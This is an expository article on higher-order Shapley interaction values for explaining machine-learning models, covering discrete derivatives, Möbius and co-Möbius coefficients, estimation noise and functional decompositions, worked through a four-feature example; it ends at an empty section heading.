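# Higher-order Shapley interaction values: discrete derivatives, subset-size weights and how the weights are derived

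## Set functions, marginal contributions and the Shapley value

A Shapley interaction value measures how much a group of features jointly contributes to a result, beyond what smaller parts of the group contribute. The features are usually the inputs of a machine-learning model, such as income and existing debt in a model that rates loan applicants, and the result is the model's output for one applicant. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might share what they earn together. The players correspond to the features, and their joint earnings correspond to the model's output.

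Interaction values extend the Shapley value, a score for single players that Lloyd Shapley introduced in *A value for n-person games* (1953). In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal credit Guillermo Owen with what was probably the first interaction index, for pairs of players, and Michel Grabisch with extending it to larger groups. Machine learning researchers adopted the Shapley value largely through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework that Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP gives each feature an importance value for one prediction.

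### From a model to a set function

The Shapley value is computed from a set function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of n features or players. Game theorists call such a function a game and interpret v(S) as what the players in S can earn without the others. Since n features have 2^n subsets, v consists of 2^n numbers, which is 16 for four features and about a million for twenty.

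A trained model normally needs a value for every feature, so defining v(S) requires deciding what it means for a feature to be absent. The simplest answer is a baseline, a second fixed input that supplies the values of the absent features. In the loan example, v({income}) is then the model's output for a made-up applicant with the real applicant's income and the baseline values for every other feature. v(all features) is the output that needs explaining, and v(no features) is the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the scores computed from this v Baseline Shapley.

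The all-zeros input is a common choice for a single baseline, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that it can produce odd scores, because zero may have no special meaning for a given feature. Many methods therefore average the absent features out, generally in one of two ways. The conditional average is the model's mean output over inputs that share the explained input's values on S, so the absent features keep their correlation with the present ones. The interventional average holds the features in S at their values and draws the absent ones from their overall distribution, ignoring that correlation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the interventional average on causal grounds in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two averages agree only when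 the features are independent. The choice between them can change the scores considerably.

Once someone has made that choice, the model itself drops out of the calculation. Every score below depends on v and on nothing else.

Game theorists set v(no players) to zero by convention, but a model rarely outputs exactly zero on its baseline. Subtracting v(no features) from every value of v fixes this without changing the scores, because they all depend on differences between values of v.

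### Averaging a feature's contribution over orderings

Let T be a set of features that does not include feature i. The marginal contribution of i to T is

v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T),

the change in the output when i joins the features already present. T is the context of the contribution. A feature generally makes different contributions in different contexts, and a single score has to combine them somehow.

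Shapley's way of combining them is to imagine the features arriving one at a time. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley defines the value of a player as the expected marginal contribution of that player to the set of players who came before, when all orderings are equally likely. Counting the orderings turns this into a formula. Fix a feature i and a context T of size t. For exactly T to precede i:

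- the t members of T must fill the first t places, which they can do in t! ways;
- feature i must take the next place;
- the remaining n − 1 − t features must fill the places after it, which they can do in (n−1−t)! ways.

There are n! orderings altogether, so the chance that exactly T precedes i is t!(n−1−t)!/n!. The Shapley value of feature i, written φ_i, weights each marginal contribution by that chance:

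φ_i = Σ_T [t!(n−1−t)!/n!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)],

where the sum runs over all subsets T of the other n − 1 features.

The factorials hide a simpler rule. The number of contexts of size t is the binomial coefficient C(n−1,t) = (n−1)!/(t!(n−1−t)!), so the weight on each one is also

t!(n−1−t)!/n! = (1/n) · 1/C(n−1,t).

Read from left to right, the second form describes drawing a context at random in two steps, first choosing a size uniformly from 0 to n − 1 and then choosing a set uniformly from those of that size. The size weight is the weight on a single context of a given size, and the size mass is the total weight on all contexts of that size. For the Shapley value, every size has the same mass, 1/n.

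One of Shapley's examples illustrates the first draw. A landlord owns a field, the other n − 1 players are landless peasants, and the crop is worth f(l) when l peasants work the field. A group without the landlord earns nothing. If the landlord arrives in position k, k − 1 peasants are already there, so the landlord's marginal contribution is f(k−1) regardless of which peasants they are. All n positions are equally likely, so the landlord's value is the average of f(0), f(1), ..., f(n−1). With three peasants who each add 1 to the crop, that average is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5, and the peasants split the other 1.5 equally.

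The Shapley value gives every context size the same total weight, divided equally among the contexts of that size. With twenty features, the empty context is the only one of size 0, so it has a weight of 1/20. The 92,378 contexts of size 9 split the same total, so each has a weight of about one in 1.8 million. A feature's marginal contribution when it arrives first or last therefore counts for far more than its contribution to any single mid-sized context.

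### The four axioms

Random arrival is a story about how to average, and a reader might reasonably ask why that story and not another. The usual answer is that the Shapley value is the only score for single features that satisfies four conditions:

- Linearity: if one set function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every context containing neither of them get equal scores.
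- Dummy: a feature that adds the same amount to every context gets exactly that amount. In particular, a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Efficiency: the scores of all the features add up to v(all features) − v(no features).

Efficiency follows from the orderings. Along any one ordering, each marginal contribution starts from the output where the previous one ended, so the contributions add up to the difference between the first output and the last. This is true of every ordering, so it is also true of their average.

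Shapley's 1967 paper lists only the axioms of symmetry, efficiency and additivity (linearity for sums only). It has no separate condition for features that change nothing, because its original form of efficiency already covers them by dividing the whole worth among the players who affect the game.

The uniqueness result holds for a given v but doesn't determine which v to choose. Sundararajan and Najmi stress that the same prediction can therefore have many different Shapley values, each unique for its own set function.

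### A running example with four features

The following function will serve as the example throughout:

F = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + 2·x1x2 + 12·x1x2x3x4.

Each x is 1 if its feature is present and 0 otherwise. Every feature adds 1 by itself, features 1 and 2 add another 2 when both are present, and all four together add a further 12. The input to explain has every feature present and the baseline has none, so v(S) is F evaluated with ones for the features in S and zeros for the rest. Its sixteen values reduce to seven cases.

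| Features present | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Any one | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 |
| Any other pair | 2 |
| 1, 2 and one of 3 or 4 | 5 |
| 3, 4 and one of 1 or 2 | 3 |
| All four | 18 |

Features 1 and 2 play identical roles in F, and so do features 3 and 4, so we only need to compute the scores of features 1 and 3. Each has eight contexts: one of size 0, three of size 1, three of size 2 and one of size 3.

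| Context size | Weight on each context | Contributions of feature 1 | Their mean | Contributions of feature 3 | Their mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/12 | 3, 1, 1 | 5/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 3, 3, 1 | 7/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 13 |

Each size has mass 1/4, so the Shapley value is the plain average of the four means. For feature 1 this is (1 + 5/3 + 7/3 + 15)/4 = 5, and for feature 3 it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 13)/4 = 4. The four scores, 5, 5, 4 and 4, add up to 18, as efficiency requires.

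The axioms lead to the same numbers without a table. By linearity, we can score each term of F separately. The term 12·x1x2x3x4 is symmetric in all four features, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 3. Features 3 and 4 have no effect on the term 2·x1x2 and get nothing from it, which leaves 1 each for features 1 and 2. Each single-feature term goes entirely to its own feature. Feature 1 gets 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 and feature 3 gets 1 + 3 = 4. The 12 is split equally because it goes to whichever feature arrives last, and each feature arrives last in a quarter of the orderings.

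The Banzhaf value, another score that Fujimoto and colleagues discuss, gives every context the same weight, here 1/8. It satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy condition, but its scores need not add up to the total output. On F, they are 3.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 2.5, which add up to 12 and leave 6 of the output unassigned.

### Different functions with the same scores

Shapley values alone don't show whether features interact. For example, the function 5x1 + 5x2 + 4x3 + 4x4, in which the features simply add those amounts, has Shapley values of 5, 5, 4 and 4. So does 10·x1x2 + 8·x3x4, in which no feature has any effect on its own.

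| Function | v({1}) | v({1,2}) | v({1,2,3}) | v(all) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 4 | 5 | 18 | 5, 5, 4, 4 |
| 5x1 + 5x2 + 4x3 + 4x4 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 5, 5, 4, 4 |
| 10·x1x2 + 8·x3x4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 18 | 5, 5, 4, 4 |

The differences matter to anyone acting on the scores. Feature 4 has a score of 4 in all three functions, but removing it from the full set lowers the output by 13 in F, 4 in the additive function and 8 in the last one.

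The four Shapley values do not contain enough information to recover the set function. With v(no features) fixed at zero, a set function on four features has fifteen free values. The Shapley values give four linear equations in those fifteen unknowns, so an eleven-dimensional family of set functions shares any given set of scores.

Shapley values also combine joint effects into single-feature scores in trained models. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) trained a nearest-neighbour classifier to predict income from census-type data with ten features, then plotted the Shapley value of age against age. The points scattered around a curve because people of the same age got different scores for it. Bordt and von Luxburg attribute the scatter to the effects of age in combination with other features, which are included in its Shapley value.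 The scatter shrank as they included separate scores in the explanation for increasingly large groups of features. Once the explanation covered groups of every size, the score for age depended only on age. Likewise, in F, feature 3 would score 1 instead of 4 if feature 4 were absent from the input, even with feature 3 unchanged.

Separating the two kinds of credit requires scores for groups. The simplest score for a pair subtracts the two features' separate values from their joint value. In F, features 1 and 2 give 4 together and 1 each alone, so the score is 2. This score misses the bonus of 12 because it covers only the case in which features 3 and 4 are absent. For this reason, Fujimoto and colleagues argue that an interaction score must also account for what happens when the pair joins other players. The discrete derivative measures the pair's joint effect in any given context. An interaction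 score then uses weights to average that effect over contexts, as the Shapley value does for a single feature.

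## The discrete derivative as a measure of joint effect

Take two features, i and j, and a context T that contains neither of them. Adding i changes the output by v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) when j is absent and by v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {j}) when j is present. Subtracting the first change from the second gives the pair's discrete derivative in context T:

Δ_ij v(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

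This is the change that j makes to i's marginal contribution. The formula treats i and j alike, so it is also the change that i makes to j's. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function with Applications to Game Theory*, call it the marginal interaction between i and j in the presence of T.

Negation is one example. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) expect a model that rates the sentiment of a text to show an interaction between "not" and the word it negates, and they think a model without one needs repair. Suppose such a model gives a score of 2 to "good" alone, −0.5 to "not" alone, −1.5 to "not good" and 0 when both words are missing. "Good" adds 2 without "not" and subtracts 1 with it, a change of −3. "Not" subtracts 0.5 without "good" and 3.5 with it, also a change of −3.

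### From pairs to larger groups

The joint effect of three features follows from the same step: take the joint effect of two of them with the third present, and subtract their joint effect with the third absent. Repeating the step defines the derivative for any set S and any context T that shares no member with S:

- Δ_∅ v(T) = v(T);
- Δ_i v(T) = v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T), the ordinary marginal contribution;
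- Δ_S v(T) = Δ_R v(T ∪ {i}) − Δ_R v(T), where i is any member of S and R is the rest of S.

For three features, this gives eight terms:

Δ_ijk v(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j,k}) − v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i,k}) − v(T ∪ {j,k}) + v(T ∪ {i}) + v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T ∪ {k}) − v(T).

The four terms that contain k are the pair formula for i and j in the context T ∪ {k}. The other four are the pair formula in the context T, with every sign reversed.

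In general, the derivative is an alternating sum over all subsets L of S, where s and l are the sizes of S and L:

Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^(s−l) v(T ∪ L).

The proof is by induction on s. When S is empty, both sides equal v(T). Now suppose the formula holds for every set of size s − 1 in every context. Choose a member i of S and let R be the rest, which has size s − 1. The recursion then gives

Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L⊆R} (−1)^(s−1−l) v(T ∪ {i} ∪ L) − Σ_{L⊆R} (−1)^(s−1−l) v(T ∪ L).

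Every subset of S either contains i or does not, so each one appears exactly once on the right. A subset without i appears in the second sum, where the minus sign in front turns (−1)^(s−1−l) into (−1)^(s−l). A subset with i appears in the first sum as L ∪ {i}. Its size is l + 1, and s − (l + 1) = s − 1 − l, so it already has the right sign. This completes the induction.

The exponent s − l is the number of members of S missing from L. Each step of the recursion subtracts the case in which one more member is absent, so each missing member contributes one minus sign. The term with the whole group present therefore always has a plus sign, while v(T), the term with the whole group absent, has a plus sign for groups of even size and a minus sign for groups of odd size.

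The recursion allows any member of S to go first. The choice makes no difference, since the alternating sum is the same whichever member one picks. Ressel (2023), in *On the compounding of higher order monotonic pseudo-Boolean functions*, gets the same result from the operation of adding a feature. Write E_i for adding i to the context and 1 for leaving the context alone, so that Δ_i = E_i − 1. Adding i and then j produces the same set as adding j and then i, so the operations commute and so do the differences. Multiplying out

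(E_i − 1)(E_j − 1) = E_iE_j − E_i − E_j + 1

reproduces the pair formula, and a product with one factor for each member of S reproduces the general sum.

Sign conventions vary. Fujimoto and colleagues also write the sum starting from the full group, with L as the set of members removed and (−1)^l as the sign, which gives the same number. Ressel also uses the reversed difference ∇_i = −Δ_i. Reversing every difference flips the sign of the derivative for groups of odd size but not even size, so anyone comparing three-way effects across papers needs to check which difference each paper uses.

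### Complementarity and redundancy

*Derivative of functions over lattices* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2007) explains the sign of the derivative using an option judged on two criteria. If the option is worth 1 when it meets both criteria and 0 otherwise, the derivative is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the criteria are complementary. If meeting either criterion is enough for the full value, the derivative is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the criteria are substitutes, or redundant. The derivative is 0 when each criterion adds its own amount whether or not the other is met.

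For a larger group, a positive derivative means that adding any one member raises the joint effect of the others. The word "redundant" is harder to apply to these groups. For example, if a function equals 1 when any feature is present and 0 otherwise, every feature is a complete substitute for every other. In the empty context, a pair has a derivative of −1, but a triple has 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = +1. When the third feature is present, adding the other two changes nothing, so their joint effect rises from −1 to 0. Fujimoto and colleagues work out the derivatives for a family of games that includes this one and find that the sign is (−1)^(s+1), which alternates with the group size s.

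A negative derivative therefore reliably indicates redundancy only for pairs of features that push the output in the same direction. "Not" and "good", for example, have a derivative of −3, but neither word could replace the other.

Game theorists classify set functions by the signs of their derivatives. A function is 2-monotone, or supermodular, if

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B)

for all sets A and B. Putting A = T ∪ {i} and B = T ∪ {j} turns this inequality into Δ_ij v(T) ≥ 0, so a feature's marginal contribution never shrinks as its context grows. For larger k, k-monotonicity compares the value of the union of any k sets with an alternating sum over their intersections. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a function is k-monotone exactly when Δ_S v(T) ≥ 0 for every group S of 2 to k members and every context T.

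The running example F is k-monotone for every k, because it is a sum of products with positive coefficients and such products never have negative derivatives. *Reasoning with random sets* (2024) gives the belief functions of evidence theory as another example. These functions measure how strongly a body of evidence supports each set of possible answers.

Three features can have a negative joint effect even when the joint effect of every pair is non-negative. One of Ressel's examples is a function of three features that equals 1 when none or one is present, 2 when two are present and 3 when all are. The joint effect of any pair is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 without the third feature and 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0 with it. The triple's derivative is the second value minus the first, 0 − 1 = −1, so the function is 2-monotone but not 3-monotone.

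When a function has diminishing returns, each feature adds less as more features join, so the derivatives for pairs are non-positive. Ressel extends this property to larger groups, calling a function k-alternating if its derivatives are non-negative for single features, non-positive for pairs, non-negative for triples, and so on up to groups of size k. The function in which any one feature suffices follows this pattern.

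### What a derivative of zero rules out

If the discrete derivative for three features is zero, the recursion implies that adding any one of them does not change the joint effect of the other two. The pairs may still interact strongly. In the function x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3, every pair has a joint effect of 1 whether or not the third feature is present, so the derivative for the triple is zero. Fujimoto and colleagues interpret zero as the absence of simultaneous interaction among all the members, and warn that it does not rule out interactions among some of them.

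The discrete derivative of a group of two or more players is zero if any member adds the same amount in every context. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) describe a game in which players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 4 alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 3 together, players 1 and 3 earn 5, players 2 and 3 earn 7, and all three earn 8. Player 1 always adds exactly 1, so every such group that includes player 1 has a derivative of zero, including the group of all three. Players 2 and 3 still have a joint effect of 7 − 2 − 4 = 1, and it remains 1 when player 1 is present.

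A zero derivative also applies only to the context in which it was measured. In F, features 3 and 4 have a derivative of 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 in the empty context, and it is still zero when only one of features 1 and 2 is present. When both are present, it is 18 − 5 − 5 + 4 = 12. Someone who tested the pair only in the empty context would wrongly conclude that features 3 and 4 do not interact.

The algebraic form of some functions makes certain discrete derivatives zero in every context. *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (2022) studies the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation lies from the centre of a dataset while allowing for correlations among the variables. The squared distance is a sum of terms that each involve at most two variables. When absent variables take their mean values, a third variable therefore cannot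 change the joint effect of the other two. All derivatives for groups of three or more variables are zero in every context, and so is any average of them.

### Total contribution and correlation

The total contribution of a group S, v(T ∪ S) − v(T), is the change in the output when all its members join the context T at once. It includes what each member adds alone, which the derivative for the whole group removes. In the additive function 5x1 + 5x2 + 4x3 + 4x4, features 1 and 2 together contribute 10 in every context, but their derivative is zero. Marichal and Mathonet (2009), in *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube*, point out that averaging total contributions measures a group's importance, while averaging derivatives measures its interaction. For a single feature, the total contribution and the derivative are equal.

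For larger groups, the total contribution is the sum of the derivatives of all the group's nonempty subsets in the same context. With features 3 and 4 already present in F, adding features 1 and 2 raises the output from 2 to 18. Features 1 and 2 each add 1 on their own in that context, so their joint effect is 14 of the total 16.

The derivative equals the group's total contribution when no incomplete part of the group changes the output. Game theorists call such a group a partnership. The four features form a partnership in the term 12·x1x2x3x4, where the derivative and the total contribution are both 12. They do not form one in F as a whole, because their total contribution there is 18 while the derivative is still 12.

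The discrete derivative measures how features combine in v, not how they vary together in the data. Strongly correlated features can have no joint effect in an additive model, and independent features can have a large one if the model multiplies them.

Grabisch and Labreuche identify a case in which the discrete derivative comes close to measuring correlation. In this case, two features can each be high or low, and v is the number of records in a dataset with a given combination of the two. The derivative is then the number of records with both features high or both low, minus the number with one high and one low. It tends to be positive when the features rise and fall together. This depends on v being a count of records, which a model's output is not.

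Correlation between features can still affect the discrete derivative through the way absent features are handled. Suppose a model computes x1 + x2, where the two features are exact copies of each other with a mean of 0. In the input being explained, both features equal 1.

| Treatment of absent features | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional average | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
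| Conditional average | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Under the conditional average, knowing one feature reveals the other, so the second adds nothing new. The derivative of −2 correctly describes this v, but it reflects redundancy in the data, and the model contains no interaction. A nonzero derivative is therefore evidence of an interaction in the model only if the method for filling in absent features does not bring in correlation from the data.

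### One pair, several joint effects

Features 1 and 2 in F have four possible contexts, since features 3 and 4 can each be present or absent.

| Context T | v(T ∪ {1,2}) | v(T ∪ {1}) | v(T ∪ {2}) | v(T) | Δ_12 v(T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| {3} | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| {4} | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| {3,4} | 18 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 |

The term 2·x1x2 contributes 2 in every row, while 12·x1x2x3x4 contributes only in the last row, where features 3 and 4 are already present and adding features 1 and 2 completes the set.

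The same column also gives the joint effects of larger groups. Adding feature 3 to the empty context leaves the pair's derivative at 2, so features 1, 2 and 3 have a joint effect of zero there. With feature 4 present, adding feature 3 raises the pair's derivative from 2 to 14, so the joint effect of the three is 12. The difference between these two joint effects, 12 − 0 = 12, is the joint effect of all four features.

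No single entry is the pair's true joint effect. The first, 2, is the pair's Möbius coefficient and leaves out the bonus of 12. The last, 14, assigns the whole bonus to this pair, although features 3 and 4 are equally necessary for it. The result therefore depends on how the entries are averaged. Equal weight on each of the four contexts gives 5, while equal total weight on each of the three context sizes gives 6.

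### Evaluations and noise

A derivative for s features requires 2^s values of v in each context: 4 for a pair, 16 for four features and 1,024 for ten. But larger groups have fewer contexts, because fewer features remain outside the group. There are 2^(n−s) contexts, so an average over all of them uses 2^s · 2^(n−s) = 2^n values. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) notes in its proofs that this average uses every subset of the n features exactly once, since any subset splits in only one way into members of S and members of the context. With twenty features, an exact score requires all 1,048,576 values, whether for a pair or a group of ten. Every other group's score can reuse the same values.

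The discrete derivative is more sensitive to errors in v for larger groups. Suppose each value of v has an independent random error with variance σ². The derivative adds and subtracts 2^s of these values, and the variances of independent errors add regardless of sign. Its variance is therefore 2^s σ², which doubles with each feature added to the group. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derives this result for the empty context, and the same reasoning applies in any other context.

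| Features in the group | Values of v per context | Variance of the derivative | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2σ² | 1.4σ |
| 2 | 4 | 4σ² | 2σ |
| 4 | 16 | 16σ² | 4σ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024σ² | 32σ |

If each value of F had an independent error with a standard deviation of 3, the derivative for all four features would have an error with a standard deviation of 12, as large as the joint effect itself. A deterministic model with a fixed baseline has no sampling error, but estimating v by averaging over a random sample of values for the absent features introduces it. Reusing the same sample for every subset can help, because any error common to all the values then cancels out of the alternating sum.

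Chen and colleagues also compared interactions across pairs of neural networks that perform the same task. The pairs were two sizes of the language model BERT classifying sentiment, the language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B predicting the next word, and two image networks recognising the digit 3. In all three comparisons, the two networks were more likely to share interactions among few features than among many. The comparison does not show whether this is because noise grows with group size or because the networks combine large groups of features differently.

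## Möbius coefficients and the inclusion–exclusion sum

The Möbius coefficient of a group S is its discrete derivative in the empty context:

m(S) = Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^(s−l) v(L).

The Möbius coefficient of the empty set is v(no features), and the coefficient of a single feature i is v({i}) − v(no features). For features 1 and 2 in F, the coefficient is 2, their joint effect when features 3 and 4 are absent. For all four features, it is 18 − 16 + 14 − 4 + 0 = 12, where the numbers are the total values of the subsets of size four, three, two, one and zero.

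The Möbius transform is the map from v to m. Game theorists call the coefficients Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi, and interpret m(S) as what remains of v(S) after subtracting the dividends of all smaller groups inside S.

The alternating signs come from the inclusion–exclusion principle, a rule for counting overlapping sets. Suppose v(S) is the number of a shop's customers who bought nothing except products in S. The number who bought exactly products a and b is v({a,b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅). Both subtractions remove the customers who bought nothing, so the last term adds them back once. In this example, m(S) is the number of customers who bought exactly the products in S, for every S.

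### Recovering the set function

Adding up the coefficients of all subsets of S, including S itself and the empty set, gives back v(S):

v(S) = Σ_{L⊆S} m(L).

To prove this, replace each m(L) by its definition and count how often each value v(K) appears. It appears once for every set L that contains K and lies inside S, with the sign (−1)^(l−k). If S has r more members than K, then C(r,j) of these sets have j more members than K. The total multiplier on v(K) is therefore

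Σ_{j=0}^{r} (−1)^j C(r,j) = (1 − 1)^r.

This is zero whenever r is at least 1. For example, when r = 2 it is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. When r = 0, K is S itself and the multiplier is 1, so only v(S) remains.

Katar (2026), in *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions*, gives a compact proof that treats the features one at a time. With a single feature, v(∅) = m(∅) and v({1}) = m(∅) + m({1}), so one subtraction recovers m from v. With more features, the transform repeats this step for each feature in turn. This is also faster than computing every alternating sum separately, because it takes n·2^(n−1) subtractions (about 10 million for twenty features) rather than a total of 3^n terms (about 3.5 billion).

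When S contains every feature, the formula shows that the coefficients add up to v(all features). The coefficients other than m(∅) add up to v(all features) − v(no features), so they are efficient without any weighting. In F, the coefficients add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 12 = 18.

### Unanimity games as building blocks

The unanimity game u_T equals 1 when all of T is present and 0 otherwise. It is the same function as the product of the presence variables of T, since such a product is 1 only if every factor is 1. The subsets of S are exactly the groups whose unanimity games equal 1 on S, so the inversion formula becomes

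v(S) = Σ_T m(T) · u_T(S).

Every set function is therefore a weighted sum of unanimity games, with the Möbius coefficients as multipliers. These multipliers are unique because the value on the empty set determines the first one, the values on single features then determine the next n, and so on through the larger groups. The 2^n unanimity games form a basis for all set functions on n features.

The coefficients of F are easy to find because F is already a sum of products. Each of the four single features has a coefficient of 1, the pair of features 1 and 2 has a coefficient of 2, the set of all four has a coefficient of 12, and the other ten coefficients are zero.

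However, simple rules can have many nonzero coefficients. Katar points out that functions in which each feature multiplies the output generally have no zero coefficients. With four features, for example, (1 + x1)(1 + x2)(1 + x3)(1 + x4) doubles with each added feature and expands into sixteen terms, each with a coefficient of 1.

The basis also simplifies the study of interaction scores, because any score that is linear in v is determined by its values for the unanimity games (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022, *Faith-Shap*). The Shapley value, for instance, splits each coefficient equally among the members of its group.

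### Joint effects in every context

The Möbius coefficients also give the discrete derivative in contexts other than the empty one:

Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L⊆T} m(S ∪ L).

The derivative is linear in v, so it can be computed one unanimity game u_R at a time. If some member of S is not in R, adding that member never changes u_R, and the derivative is 0. If all of S is in R, the derivative is 1 when the context T contains the rest of R and 0 otherwise. The derivative of v is therefore the sum of the coefficients m(S ∪ L) over all subsets L of T.

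For features 1 and 2 in the context {3,4}, the formula gives

m({1,2}) + m({1,2,3}) + m({1,2,4}) + m({1,2,3,4}) = 2 + 0 + 0 + 12 = 14,

which matches the value calculated directly from v. In the context {3}, only the first two terms remain, and the joint effect is 2.

Game theorists call a function k-additive if every coefficient for groups of more than k features is zero. The joint effect of any k features is then the same in all contexts, because the sum has at most one nonzero term. The choice of weights therefore doesn't change the interaction value of a group of size k, as long as the weights add up to 1.

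### Measuring from the full set

Grabisch and colleagues also define a mirror image of the Möbius coefficient, measured with all other features present. The co-Möbius coefficient b(S) is the discrete derivative of S in the context that contains every feature outside S. Setting T to that context in the formula above gives

b(S) = Σ_{R⊇S} m(R).

The co-Möbius transform of a group S adds up the Möbius coefficients of S and of every larger group that contains S. In terms of the original values, it compares the full input with inputs that have some or all of the features in S removed. For a pair of features i and j, it is v(all) − v(all except i) − v(all except j) + v(all except i and j).

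| Group in F | Möbius coefficient | Co-Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 0 | 18 |
| Feature 1 or feature 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Feature 3 or feature 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Any other pair | 0 | 12 |
| Any three features | 0 | 12 |
| All four features | 12 | 12 |

The bonus of 12 appears once in the Möbius column but contributes to every row of the co-Möbius column, because the bonus is lost if any one feature is removed. The co-Möbius coefficients of all fifteen nonempty groups add up to 190, while the output is 18. To recover v, we use an alternating sum of the coefficients, in which groups of odd size have a minus sign. For example, removing features 1 and 2 from the full input leaves 18 − 15 − 15 + 14 = 2, the value of features 3 and 4.

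Some functions are simpler to describe with co-Möbius coefficients than with Möbius coefficients. For example, the function that equals 1 when any of four features is present, and 0 otherwise, has a Möbius coefficient of 1 or −1 for each of the fifteen nonempty subsets. Its co-Möbius coefficients are nonzero only for the empty set and the full set, because removing features makes no difference as long as one remains.

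### A decomposition of the model

The coefficients above describe a model at one fixed input. Bordt and von Luxburg show that, as the input x varies, they also break the model f into simpler functions. Their result requires v(all features) to be the model's output f(x), and v(S) to depend only on the input's values for the features in S. Both the conditional and the interventional average meet this condition. Since m(S) combines only values v(L) with L inside S, it also depends only on the features in S. Writing it as f_S(x_S), the inversion formula becomes

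f(x) = Σ_S f_S(x_S).

This is a functional decomposition into a sum of a constant, a function for each feature, a function for each pair of features, and so on. Bordt and von Luxburg call it the Shapley-GAM, after the generalized additive models (GAMs) used in statistics, which are sums of the same kind.

Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, with means of 2 and 3. Here x1 and x2 are the features' actual values and no longer mark presence. Averaging out the absent features gives v(∅) = 6, v({1}) = 3x1, v({2}) = 2x2 and v({1,2}) = x1x2. The decomposition is then

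x1x2 = 6 + 3(x1 − 2) + 2(x2 − 3) + (x1 − 2)(x2 − 3).

The model's formula has a single product, but its decomposition also has terms for the separate features. Reading coefficients off a formula, as with F, works only when the formula is written in presence variables.

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) equates this construction with a classical decomposition from statistics when the features are independent. It notes that the components are then uncorrelated, so the variance of the model's output splits into a separate share for each group of features.

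The decomposition is unique only for a given v. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every way of writing f as such a sum corresponds to some v that satisfies their condition, and vice versa. One of their examples is the model x1 + x2, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. The interventional average gives the pair an interaction of 0, while the conditional average gives −ρ(x1 + x2), which agrees with the −2 found earlier for two identical features.

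### The checkerboard experiment

When v is an average over data, it has to be estimated from a sample. Bordt and von Luxburg used a function with known coefficients to test how large a group can be before its coefficient becomes too hard to estimate.

The function is a k-dimensional checkerboard. Dividing each of k features into equal intervals cuts the space into cells, and the output alternates between 0 and 1 from one cell to the next. If the data are spread evenly over the board and there are equal numbers of 0 and 1 cells, the average output is one half given any fewer than k features, while knowing all k determines the output. The only interaction is therefore the one among all k features.

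Bordt and von Luxburg estimated the coefficients for groups of up to ten features. They used between 100 and 1,000,000 samples for each value of v and repeated the procedure on five random datasets. With small samples, effects appeared for groups of fewer than k features, whose true effects are zero. For the three-dimensional board, these spurious effects vanished as the sample grew and the estimate became precise. For the seven-dimensional board, the seven-way effect was reliably detectable, but measuring it precisely would have required a prohibitive number of samples. A seven-way coefficient combines 128 estimated values of v, compared with 8 for a three-way coefficient.

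The checkerboard is an extreme case because it has no lower-order effects, but the same problem arose with a trained model. Bordt and von Luxburg decomposed a nearest-neighbour classifier three times, using 500, 5,000 and 133,549 samples for each value of v. With 500 samples, the effects of single features were precise, but spurious effects appeared among groups of four and five features. With 5,000, the totals for each order looked almost the same as with 133,549, although many small higher-order coefficients were still imprecise. An estimated explanation can therefore show the right amount of interaction but attribute it to the wrong features.

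### How many coefficients trained models need

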